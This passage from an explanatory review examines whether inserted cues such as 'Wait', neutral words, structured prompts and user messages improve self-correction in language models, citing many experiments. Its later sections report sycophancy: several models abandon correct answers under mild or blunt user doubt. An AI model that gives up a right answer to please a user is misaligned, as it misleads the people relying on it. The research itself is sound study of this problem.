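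The 18 runs mentioned earlier were all of this kind and started from nine pretrained models. Accuracy on competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In every run but one, the finished model still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was artificially low because the test format didn't suit the untrained model, but a 7-billion-parameter model that rose from 16.9% to 76.0% never used the word. In the researchers' own runs, "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it. Nearly all the words of this kind at the start of sentences were "however".

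The exception was a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, which ended up writing "wait" 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly in genuine corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Training a larger Qwen3 model the same way didn't have this effect. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's pretraining data already included examples of this habit, though Qwen's published description of the data neither confirms this nor rules it out.

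By contrast, of 14 models that did not write "wait" before fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per thousand tokens afterward, and the median was about 3.5. The remaining model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, learned to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Some models write "wait" after pretraining alone, such as MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, whose pretraining data included reasoning material.

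Whether reinforcement learning then makes "Wait" more or less common depends on the training method. OLMo-3 already used the word before reinforcement learning, and its developers' method raised the frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. When Kou and colleagues applied their own method to the same starting model, the word became slightly rarer. They also used 512 example solutions to teach a small model to write "Wait", which brought it to 7.5 uses per thousand tokens, and then applied reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, the word appeared nowhere in more than three million tokens of output, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when they allowed much longer answers, so the length limit wasn't the cause.

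The study compares models that differ in many respects, and it counts uses of the word "wait", although a model can re-examine its work without writing it. Even so, the results show that the word can't be used as a general sign of skill, because some models became very good at mathematics without it and others write it constantly because it was frequent in their training examples.

A model that rarely writes "wait" may still respond to it as a cue. Kou and colleagues found that the OLMo-2 7B base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens, yet versions of OLMo-2 responded to "Wait," in the Essential AI experiments. A model can learn what usually follows the word without often producing it, so how often it writes the word is weak evidence of whether the cue will work.

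As in the "chicken" experiment, a cue probably calls up whatever a particular model's training has tied to the word. In a model trained on many traces, "Wait" may call up a full re-examination. In a model that marks its corrections with "however", it may call up something weaker, or something learned from dialogue. This is an inference from where the word comes from. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps to see what models would do, but neither of their methods for detecting a revision was accurate enough to settle the question. A cue's success in one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, even when the two are equally good at the task.

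### A test to run before relying on a cue

These results suggest a fairly simple test. The engineer picks problems the model usually solves, so that it has the knowledge it needs, and writes a partial solution to each with one mistake. In the jacket problem, the mistake could be "25% off and 10% on makes 15% off". She puts this text in the model's own message and lets it continue, once with no cue, once with the cue and once with a neutral word such as "Next". She also gives the model the same text in a user's message and, in a last version, points out the faulty step.

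| When the model corrects the mistake | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With no cue | It already uses the skill, so a cue can add little |
| After the cue but not after "Next" | It has an unused skill, and this cue triggers it |
| Only when the text is the user's | It has an unused skill, but this cue doesn't trigger it |
| Only when someone points out the step | It can repair the mistake but not find it |
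| Never | It probably lacks the skill, or the text has misled it too far |

In practice the answers will be percentages, and small differences between them mean little. With 100 problems in each version, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. A model may also fall into one row for arithmetic slips and another for planning mistakes, so it's worth planting the kinds of mistake that matter for the task.

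The engineer should run the same test on correct partial solutions. If the model has correctly calculated that the reduced price is $60, the cue shouldn't make it abandon that step. Without these cases, she can measure the correction rate but not the corruption rate, and she can't distinguish a model that finds mistakes from one that rejects steps whether or not they're correct. Kou and colleagues also pair correct and faulty solutions in their test of what "wait" signals.

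Planted mistakes show whether the model has a skill to trigger, but not how often that skill will help in use. To estimate this, the engineer has to collect mistakes that the model makes by itself, add the cue, and count how many it corrects. If Tsui's figures are any guide, the model will correct a far smaller share of these than of planted mistakes. The engineer should also compare the cue with using the same computing time for fresh attempts. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, three copies of a model that criticised each other's work scored 83.0% after producing nine answers between them, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

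## Choosing the words of the cue

Once an engineer knows that a model has an unused skill, she has to decide what to write in the cue. Prediction 2 was that the wording matters mainly when it adds a step, such as fixing errors after a check, and much less when it only rephrases the request.

### General and specific prompts for people

The science education researcher Elizabeth Davis compared two kinds of reflection prompts in a 2003 study of 178 middle school students working on a complex science project. Generic prompts asked students to stop and think, while directed prompts also hinted at what might be productive to think about. Students who got generic prompts developed a more coherent understanding. Directed prompts more often led to unproductive reflection, and students who reflected unproductively did worse on the project. The advantage of generic prompts appeared among students with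 some autonomy, so it may not hold for those who need more guidance.

Hübner and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Davis's finding, since adding a question about remedies raised their students' scores. The two findings may be compatible, because students could use the question about remedies to decide what to do about whatever gap they had found, while a directed hint concerns a particular topic that they may not have difficulty with. This is only a guess, because the students in the two studies also differed in age and subject. A Times Higher Education article on science teaching cites Davis's finding but recommends a middle course, with prompts that are "more open-ended, yet not vague".

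A directed cue could mislead a model on the jacket problem. If the model wrongly combines the percentages and takes 15% off $80, an engineer might insert "Check the multiplication". The multiplication is correct, so the model would confirm it and keep the wrong price, perhaps with more confidence. The cue "Wait" doesn't direct the model to a particular step.

A closer human parallel is a doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis, because the new answer replaces the old one and may be worse. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, Norman and colleagues (2014) gave 20 written cases to two groups of Canadian residents (doctors in training). They told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent about 20 seconds longer on each case and got 45.0% right, against 44.5% for the quick group. The groups came from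 successive years and were not randomly assigned, but their accuracy was almost the same.

Mamede and colleagues (2010) used a structured procedure instead. Internal medicine residents went back to cases they had just diagnosed quickly and listed the findings that supported their diagnosis, the findings that counted against it, and the findings they would have expected but didn't see. They then considered alternatives in the same way. Their accuracy improved. However, the researchers had chosen cases that resembled ones the residents had recently seen but had different diagnoses, so many first answers were wrong for a reason the residents could notice on a second look. No group took a second look without the procedure. The two studies fit prediction 2, since a general request for care had no measurable effect and a request with added steps seemed to help, but neither study compared the two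 kinds of instruction directly.

### Whether the words matter or only the extra text

"Wait" became the standard cue through tinkering. Willison (2025), in *r1.py script to run R1 with a min-thinking-tokens parameter*, describes a program by Theia Vogel that replaced the end-of-thinking marker in DeepSeek-R1 models with "Wait, but", "So" or "Hmm". If "So", which doesn't suggest that anything is wrong, works as well as "Wait", the benefit may come from making the model write more rather than from the particular word.

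Muennighoff and colleagues compared several options when they introduced budget forcing. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, their model scored 53.3% with "Wait". It solved one fewer problem, scoring 50.0%, with "Hmm", with "Alternatively", and with the marker suppressed without a replacement.

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, ran a much larger comparison. They took three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output and forced each to continue up to three times. Sampling each problem 6 to 64 times brought the standard errors below one point. Besides the usual words, they tried the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again". They also trained a new token that corresponds to no English word. It started with the same internal representation as "Wait", and they then adjusted only that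 representation, using reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test and model size | No cue | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | "Critique..." | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems, 1.5B | 78.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
| School word problems, 7B | 88.8 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 94.9 |
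| School word problems, 8B | 78.4 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 93.8 |
| Competition problems, 1.5B | 79.9 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Competition problems, 7B | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| Competition problems, 8B | 79.6 | 81.9 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 |

"Wait" and "Hmm" never differed by more than 0.7 points, so swapping one similar cue for another hardly matters. "Alternatively" helped less. On the hardest competition problems, all the cues did about the same as no cue, except in the 8B model, where they gained a few points.

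The results for "Critique your previous step and try again" count against prediction 2. This is the most explicit cue, an instruction to check the work and then try again, which is the kind of added step that helped Hübner's students. Yet performance with it ranged from 2.0 points worse than no cue to 0.7 points better. One possible reason is that an order addressed to "you" seldom appears in the middle of a model's own reasoning, so the training data contained few examples of what should follow it. "Hmm" gives no specific instruction, but it comes before many re-examinations in the training data.

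The trained token did better than "Wait" in every row of the table. This shows that an inserted token can have a large effect without meaning anything to a human reader. Part of that effect had little to do with reasoning, though. During training the token earned a reward for correct answers and another for putting answers in the expected format. When Ringel and colleagues counted only answers in that format, the results for the smallest model on the word problems changed a great deal:

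| How answers were scored | No cue | "Wait" | "Critique..." | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected format only | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 80.9 |
| Other formats accepted too | 78.1 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |

"Wait" appears to hurt under the strict rule and help under the lenient one, while "Critique" appears to do the opposite. The model put 77% of its answers in the expected format after "Wait", compared with 83% after no cue and 87% after "Critique". An engineer who used the strict rule would pick the wrong cue.

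Wording mattered far more in an experiment by Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025), reported in *Well, Keep Thinking*. They inserted a phrase the first time Llama-3.1-8B was likely to end its response. On a set of simple arithmetic questions, the model scored 15.6% with no insertion, 50.6% with "Well", 33.3% with "I might be wrong.", 26.7% with the symbol "#", 21.1% with "Wait" and 12.2% with "Keep reasoning." Jin and colleagues suggest that "Well" works because it encourages the model to continue without steering it.

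A simpler explanation is that the model often hadn't started answering. On a similar test, 58% of its wrong answers were empty. "Well" is a natural way to begin an answer, whereas "Wait" normally interrupts something. Once the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, the model scored 77.2% without any insertion and 78.3% with "Well". On harder word problems, with the same sentence added, "Well" lowered the score from 48.9% to 34.3%. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of word matters greatly for getting a model to begin reasoning, but it shows little about getting it to reconsider.

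Kou and colleagues compared reflection words with neutral ones directly. They took 300 partial solutions that ended in a correct step, inserted a word and let OLMo-3 continue. Another model then judged whether the next three sentences revised the step, without seeing the inserted word. The table shows how often it found a revision.

| Version of OLMo-3 | Nothing | "Next," | "Okay," | "Hmm," | "Wait," | "Hold on," |
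|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 13.2% | 20.8% | 21.3% |

Words that people use to stop themselves, such as "Wait,", had a clear effect on whether the model re-examined a step. Neutral words such as "Next," had almost none, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the effect. The judge was unreliable, however. Its agreement with human labels was only 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After reinforcement learning, the difference between "Wait," and "Next," was about 15 points with this judge and about 5 with a second one. The choice of word does seem to matter, but these figures aren't a reliable guide to how much. All these steps were correct, so the table doesn't show whether a re-examination would find a mistake.

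A word's effect can also depend on its position. "Okay," had no effect after a finished step, but *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that it triggers reasoning at the start of a response. This fits the "chicken" experiment, in which the opening word led to reasoning only in the copy that had learned to reason after it.

### Why a good word for one model may fail in another

If a cue works because of what a model has learned to write after it, the best word should vary between models. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul test budget forcing on different model families, including models without reasoning training, and ask whether other keywords can replace "Wait". They report that budget forcing helps in some cases but not in others.

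Other experiments also found mixed results. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that budget forcing left a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at about its usual accuracy and could make a 70-billion-parameter one worse. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) appended "Wait" up to 20 times to the reasoning of models trained on R1's output, which made the reasoning longer and less accurate. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) mainly tested whether "Wait" could repair a model that further training had damaged. When it applied the same rule to undamaged models, their scores fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with one larger drop of 9.3.

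*SkillFactory* (2025) gave each of three models a trigger phrase chosen for that model. The researchers had trained one of the models to label its attempts and reflections, and its trigger was the label that opens a new attempt. This raised that model's score on a number puzzle from 17.5% to 22.8% but lowered its score on school word problems from 67.7% to 66.1%. Across the three models and four tasks, the changes ranged from −2.3 to +5.3 points. Even a phrase that a model has learned to treat as a signal for another attempt doesn't reliably improve its answers. Some of the gains were mechanical, because inserting the phrase freed a model that was stuck repeating the same passage.

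### What happens when the words are banned

Wang, Feng and colleagues tried the opposite intervention in *Wait, We Don’t Need to “Wait”! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, stops models from writing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" by setting the words' scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. They tested it on five families of reasoning models, using ten sets of problems involving text, images and video. The traces became 27% to 51% shorter, and accuracy stayed roughly the same.

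Hwang and colleagues help explain why removing every "wait" didn't reduce accuracy more. They followed the probability of a model's final answer through its trace and found that it tends to jump when the model settles on an answer. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or redirects the reasoning, while one after it usually begins a double-check or a restatement of something the model has already worked out. Banning the later kind shortens the trace a lot and changes few answers.

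Budget forcing inserts "Wait" when the model is about to stop, normally after it has settled on an answer. The model's own "waits" tend to be least productive at that point, which is a reason to expect small gains from the cue. But NoWait doesn't prove that inserted cues are useless. A model that can't write reflection tokens can still reflect, for example by writing "but 10% of what?" and correcting the jacket price. NoWait also removes words that the model would have written by itself, whereas an engineer adds a cue where the model would have written something else. The models in these tests might have missed a mistake with or without the ban, and only a test that inserts a cue can show whether they would have caught it.

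### Cues that set out several steps

Metacognitive Prompting, which Wang and Zhao proposed in 2023, has the model state its understanding of the question, make a preliminary judgment, evaluate that judgment critically, decide on an answer and rate its confidence. The prompt includes all five stages as a standing instruction before the model starts.

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, argue that these stages should be based on psychology rather than intuition. Their prompt follows Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking through planning, monitoring and evaluation. For a programming task, the model first restates the task and outlines a plan. It then tracks its reasoning and checks for errors as it writes, and finally reviews the program against the tests in the question.

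They compared both prompts with a plain question and with a request to reason step by step, which is a useful control because it produces extra reasoning without asking for any checks. Llama-3-8B had no special reasoning training, while Qwen3-8B writes a reasoning trace by default. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | Plain question | Step by step | Metacognitive Prompting | Brown's phases |
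|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, school word problems | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3, writing programs | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3, predicting a program's output | 5.3 | 25.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3, finding and correcting errors | 52.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3, school word problems | 91.7 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3, writing programs | 74.9 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3, predicting a program's output | 55.5 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
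| Qwen3, finding and correcting errors | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

Brown's phases lowered Llama-3's score on word problems by about 11 points. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that a model without reasoning training loses track of the mathematics while trying to follow the required format. On the error-correction task, the phases beat the plain question by 15 points, which Elenjical and colleagues count as a success. But the step-by-step prompt beat the plain question by 22 points, so the gain doesn't require metacognitive wording. On Qwen3, the phases beat the step-by-step prompt by less than a point on three tasks and trailed it by almost six on the fourth. On two further tests, of misleading questions and competition mathematics, the phases beat the step-by-step prompt by less than 1.4 points.

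Two details of the design may have lowered the structured prompts' scores. On word problems, the version of Metacognitive Prompting used here had the model re-evaluate its assumptions before it computed the solution, when there was no answer yet to check. The researchers also limited every response to 2,048 tokens, which puts prompts that require more writing at a disadvantage. Qwen3 solved under 6% of the competition problems whichever prompt it was given, probably because it often hit the limit before it reached an answer.

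The researchers also asked volunteers to examine Qwen3's reasoning in 580 pairs of responses, each with one response to Brown's phases and one to another prompt. The volunteers found 24 errors among the responses to the phases and 43 among the others. They judged how far the model got with each error:

| Step | Brown's phases (24 errors) | Other prompts (43 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged a possible error | 15 | 22 |
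| Diagnosed it correctly | 14 | 12 |
| Improved the answer | 12 | 7 |

With the other prompts, the model often acknowledged that something might be wrong but couldn't identify what. With Brown's phases, it nearly always identified the error once it had acknowledged a problem. This is the best evidence here that extra steps help a model get from monitoring to control, but it is still weak. The numbers are small, and the two columns contain different errors, so those that remained under Brown's phases may have been easier to diagnose. The volunteers also judged the responses to the phases more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons, though visible headings for planning and checking may have impressed them regardless of the quality of the checks.

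The steps in these prompts are probably close to what a model with reasoning training already does, and they interfere with the task for a model without that training. Neither result supports using a long structured cue by default.

### Controls that separate the words from the extra text

A comparison between a cue and no cue can't show why the cue worked. Part of the effect comes from interrupting the model and making it continue, which any word would do. A neutral word of the same length in tokens, inserted in the same place, separates this part from the rest:

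cue − no insertion = (neutral word − no insertion) + (cue − neutral word)

In Kou and colleagues' figures for OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning, inserting "Wait," raised the rate of revision by 7.9 points over no insertion, while inserting "Next," raised it by 1.2. The choice of word accounts for the other 6.7 points. They also planned a version with a random function word, in case "Next," has an effect of its own. Such controls matter because some cues work no better than an unrelated word. Jeon and colleagues, for example, found that "turtle" did about as well as "wait" inside a model's reasoning.

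Comparing the cue with a neutral word doesn't control for the length of the response that follows. "Wait" may lead the model to write another thousand tokens while "Next" leads it straight to an answer, and the longer response might do better just because it is longer. The engineer therefore needs a second comparison in which both versions use the same total number of tokens. Jeon and colleagues keep the retained reasoning and the new text together within the original limit. The budget-forcing test in *SkillFactory* lacks this control, because the models had 4,096 tokens without the cue and up to 8,192 with it. A response cut off at 4,096 tokens could improve under the higher limit even if the cue did nothing. A shared limit may leave some responses unfinished, as the competition results in *Think²* suggest, so it helps to report how many.

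The engineer also needs to know what a fresh attempt would have achieved. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries. If she throws away its answer and lets it start again, a wrong answer becomes right with probability p and a right answer becomes wrong with probability 1 − p. The average change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × p − p × (1 − p) = 0

On problems that the model solves 60% of the time, starting again "corrects" 60% of the wrong answers without any reflection, and spoils 40% of the right ones. A high correction rate by itself is therefore no evidence that a cue made the model find its mistakes. The cue must also spoil far fewer right answers than a fresh attempt would.

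Fresh attempts are a stronger baseline when the engineer takes the most common answer from several. The comparison has to use the same model on both sides. Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting couldn't match their cued model and concluded that longer reasoning works better. But the votes came from the model before they trained it on reasoning traces, so the comparison mixes the effects of the cue and the training. Jeon and colleagues compare 32 attempts by the uncued model with 16 attempts, each of which the model may revise once, so both sides get up to 32 rounds of generation.

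With these controls in place, choosing between near-synonyms isn't worth much effort. If two cues both leave a model at about 90% accuracy and one is really half a point better, the engineer would need roughly 29,000 independent answers per cue for the difference to reach two standard errors. She would learn more by comparing a few different kinds of cue, such as "Wait", "Next", a full instruction and the phrase the model itself uses when it corrects a mistake.

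## Choosing whose voice the cue speaks in

In most trials, learners knew that the prompts came from a teacher, though in a few they wrote their own. With a language model, the engineer has to choose between an inline cue, which looks like the model's own words, and a message from the user. None of the five predictions covers this choice, so the evidence has to come from tests on models.

### The same words inline and in a user's message

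Jeon and colleagues compared the two directly. They collected wrong solutions that Qwen3-4B had written to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition and truncated each one at ten evenly spaced points. From each point they generated 16 continuations with nothing added and counted how many reached the right answer. Continuations from early points often succeeded, but in the traces they plot, the success rate fell sharply at some point and stayed low, probably because the preceding text now led the model to fail in the same way.

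They then added a short text at each cut in one of two formats. If q is the question, r the reasoning before the cut and c the added text, the model continued from the dots in

inline: user(q) + model(r, c, …)

turn: user(q) + model(r) + user(c) + model(…)

Every text tested, from "Wait" and "turtle" to whole instructions, raised the success rate substantially when placed in a user's message but changed it little when inserted inline.

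In one example from Jeon and colleagues, a model working on a geometry problem about a hexagon had started to repeat itself. When "Resolve this concisely." was inserted into its reasoning, the model carried on in the same way and got the problem wrong. When the same sentence came from the user, the model started a new explanation and reached the correct answer, 80. They suggest that the model treats a few words inserted after thousands of its own as part of its reasoning, while the markers around a user's message present them as an instruction from outside.

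### Picking the cut and the answers to redo

To use this in practice, an engineer needs to know where to cut and which solutions to redo. Jeon and colleagues trained a small component for each decision and left the reasoning model unchanged. They call the whole method UPTURN.

The component that picks the cut has about 130,000 parameters. It considers only the ends of paragraphs, where a step of reasoning is usually complete. A separate small language model, also unchanged, reads the question and the solution and produces a list of numbers h for each paragraph end, based only on the text up to that point. The trained component turns h into a score f(h), and the scores determine how likely each cut is:

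probability of cutting at t = exp(f(h at t)) ÷ sum of exp(f(h)) over all paragraph ends

During training, the software tried up to eight cuts in each failed solution and generated eight continuations from each cut, always with "Resolve this concisely." as a user message. The reward for a cut was the share of its continuations that reached the right answer, so nobody had to mark the faulty step. Training then made cuts more likely if their reward was above the average for that solution and less likely if it was below. In use, the software takes the cut with the highest score.

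The second component, called the gate, estimates whether a finished solution is right. It has 66,000 parameters, and Jeon and colleagues trained it on 2,874 solutions labelled right or wrong. The software redoes a solution once if the gate's estimate is below 0.4 or if the solution has no final answer, which was the case for 79% of solutions. A perfect gate would have raised the final accuracy by only 0.6 points.

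The UPTURN experiments covered four reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 37.1% with 32 separate attempts at each problem and 55.3% with UPTURN, which used 16 attempts plus revisions. The gain ranged from 11.5 points for QwQ-32B to 30.3 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

These averages slightly overstate the method's advantage. Making more attempts doesn't change the average accuracy of an attempt, so the baseline got no benefit from its 16 extra attempts. In a fairer comparison, where the gate picks one answer per problem from each pool, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, still a large gain.

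The learned cuts did better than random cuts or restarting the solution. A component trained on one model's failures raised another model's accuracy by 17.2 points on average, nearly as much as the 18.2 points from one trained on that model's own failures. Without retraining, the method also raised accuracy by 13 to 19 points on graduate-level science questions.

### How much of the gain comes from the change of sender

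The experiment changed several things at once, including how much room the model had to finish, so it doesn't establish that models follow cues in the user's voice and ignore cues in their own. Every solution had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's fresh attempts at one of the competitions averaged about 7,700, so many probably hit the limit. The token counts that Jeon and colleagues report imply that the redone parts averaged only about 2,700. The instruction "Resolve this concisely." may have helped partly by getting the model to finish.

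The results with higher token limits support this explanation. Jeon and colleagues compared UPTURN with AlphaOne and CyclicReflex, the two inline methods described earlier, on three of the models. All three methods redid the same flagged solutions. The table gives average accuracy by the number of new tokens allowed per redone solution.

| Method | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaOne | 32.6% | 55.0% |
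| CyclicReflex | 35.7% | 57.2% |
| UPTURN | 59.8% | 62.2% |

Doubling the limit raised the scores of both inline methods by more than 20 points and UPTURN's by less than three. The smaller difference that remained isn't purely an effect of the sender, because the inline methods restarted each solution from the question, while UPTURN kept the part before the cut. In a separate test against plain repeated attempts, tripling the limit eliminated UPTURN's advantage on both Qwen3 models but left a 7-point gain on the DeepSeek model.

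Turn injection also closes the reasoning trace if the cut falls inside one. For the DeepSeek model, which gained most, the software opened the new message with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to writing a solution. An empty user message still beat the baseline on all three models tested, as did "Turtle." An empty message gives no instruction, so some of the effect must come from closing the old message and starting a new one. The wording also mattered, since "Resolve this concisely." worked best.

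There is still some evidence that the format itself matters. Even when Jeon and colleagues trained a separate component to find the best places to cut the trace for inline cues, those cues produced smaller gains than user messages on every model under the same token limit. The missing control would close the trace as a user message does but put the cue at the start of a new message from the model, so that only the sender differed.

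Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, come closer to isolating the sender's effect, although they varied the source of the mistake rather than the source of the cue. They planted a false statement such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning, and a user message then asked the model to audit its work. In the other versions, they also repeated the false statement outside the reasoning, for example as a user message or an entry in the system's memory. The repetition raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the statement by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 model-task combinations.

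For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, they separated the label from the boundary:

| How the false statement appeared | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in plain brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated between tags with no meaning | 40.0% |
| Repeated as a system memory | 70.0% |

So a boundary that names no source accounts for a little under half of the increase, and the label accounts for the rest. Putting "Wait," before the statement in a user's message made no clear difference. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, chosen because the model hadn't corrected the mistake when it wasn't asked for an audit.

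The first row matters most for designing a cue. Even though the request to audit came from a user, the model rejected the statement in only 5 of 30 cases. However, it often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, and repeating the statement elsewhere did not significantly change its final answers. An outside label may therefore help a model name a mistake more than it helps the model avoid one.

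### When a user's doubt costs a right answer

In the comparison of the two formats, every solution was wrong, so a change could only help. In ordinary use many answers are right, and a user message, unlike an inline cue, risks making a model give up a right answer because someone seems to doubt it. Training on human preferences can teach models sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older experiment in which "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models.

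In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer without giving any new information.

| Model | Right answers dropped after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers dropped after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
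| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

Asking "Are you sure?" halved GPT-5.2's score, from 133 to 67, but slightly raised Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed after the question but collapsed when the model was told it was wrong. An engineer therefore can't assume that a gentle challenge is safer than a blunt one, or that a result from one model will hold for another.

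These figures also show why a gate is useful. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected 9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 54% of its right ones. If those rates stayed the same, the question would raise accuracy only in groups where fewer than about one in seven answers were right to begin with.

Saadat and Nemzer didn't include a neutral request to answer again, so some of the changes might have happened without any expression of doubt. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) did include one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, first got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. After "Again, briefly", it dropped 12 right answers and fixed 4 wrong ones. After "I think that's wrong", it dropped 71 and fixed 12, so most of the losses came from the expression of doubt.

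When the user supplied the correct answer along with the challenge, the model fixed 65 of its 81 mistakes. This fits prediction 1, but such a message gives away the answer and is dangerous if the user is mistaken. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the model dropped 77 correct ones. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer raised by 14 to 50 points the rate at which models followed the user. Sycophancy tests in which the user proposes an answer may therefore overstate the risk from a cue that only asks the model to check its answer.

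A changed answer isn't always a sign of deference, however. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent commercial models and compared every challenge with a control that omitted only the challenging sentence. On 240 short moral dilemmas, a mild challenge that named no alternative raised the share of changed verdicts by 21.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 4.7 for GPT-5 mini. When the user instead stated the opposite opinion, the share rose by 13.1 points for Haiku and 38.1 for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts in either case. Models changed their verdicts much more often on dilemmas where their own repeated answers had been split.

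Dilemmas have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. A challenge often made Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo the calculation. Under most of the challenges, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended on the right answer. It was far more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without showing any working, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The same message can therefore act as a reflection cue for one model and as social pressure for another.

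Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before replying, which may have made deference more likely. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that reasoning versions gave in to users up to 21.6% less than other models of the same family, and larger models up to 81.4% less.

An argument can be more likely to change a model's answer when it is attributed to the model itself than when it comes from an outside voice. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven leading models with arguments against their answers. Attributing the argument to the model itself increased the share of changed answers for all seven, by 7.1 points on average. This contradicts the idea that models defer only to other people, but it may not carry over to a one-word cue, because the challenges were full arguments for another answer.

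### Asking for the work again without doubting the answer

The harm in these tests came from messages that questioned an answer still in the model's context. "Resolve this concisely." doesn't suggest an error, and the software has already deleted everything after the cut, normally including the answer. Jeon and colleagues varied the gate's threshold, which gives a rough idea of how such a message affects right answers. When they redid every solution instead of the most doubtful 64%, average accuracy fell from 55.6% to 55.2%. Most of the additional solutions must have been right already, so redoing them lost about one correct answer per hundred, net of any mistakes fixed.

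Deleting the old answer may also help when that answer is wrong. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models were more confident in their first answer when they could see it, and were then less willing to change it when given good advice.

However, the method can lower accuracy. When Jeon and colleagues applied it to solutions that the DeepSeek model had already rewritten after reflecting on its first attempt, accuracy on one set of problems fell from 87.0% to 82.0%. They didn't test "Are you sure?" at the points where they cut the solutions, so we can't tell whether the other solutions were protected because the cue expressed no doubt or because the answer was missing.

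For the jacket problem, this suggests cutting the solution before "15% of 80" and sending "Work out the final price" as the user, rather than leaving the $68 in place and asking whether the model is sure. If the engineer can't edit the model's text, she can still ask for the calculation without expressing doubt or naming a price. Sometimes she can't choose the voice because the model's reasoning can't be edited. In Huang and Zhang's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was available only as an encrypted record, so nobody could insert a "Wait" into it.

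With an inline cue, the model isn't deferring to a user, but the cue can still lead it to change right answers to wrong ones. When the cue is in a user's message, the control should be a neutral request to answer again, such as "Again, briefly." If the model changes its answer just as often after that request, it isn't responding to the cue.

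## Deciding when to cue

Prediction 3 was that cues help struggling performers more than skilled ones. If it holds for models, an engineer shouldn't add a cue to every answer, because a right answer can only get worse. She needs to know roughly how often the model is right, and ideally which answers are doubtful.

Mental load is the usual explanation for expertise reversal, the same pattern in learners. A beginner has no plan, so a prompt saves her effort. A skilled student has to fit the prompt into the plan she already has, which takes attention away from the task. If that is right, teachers should adapt prompts to the learner.

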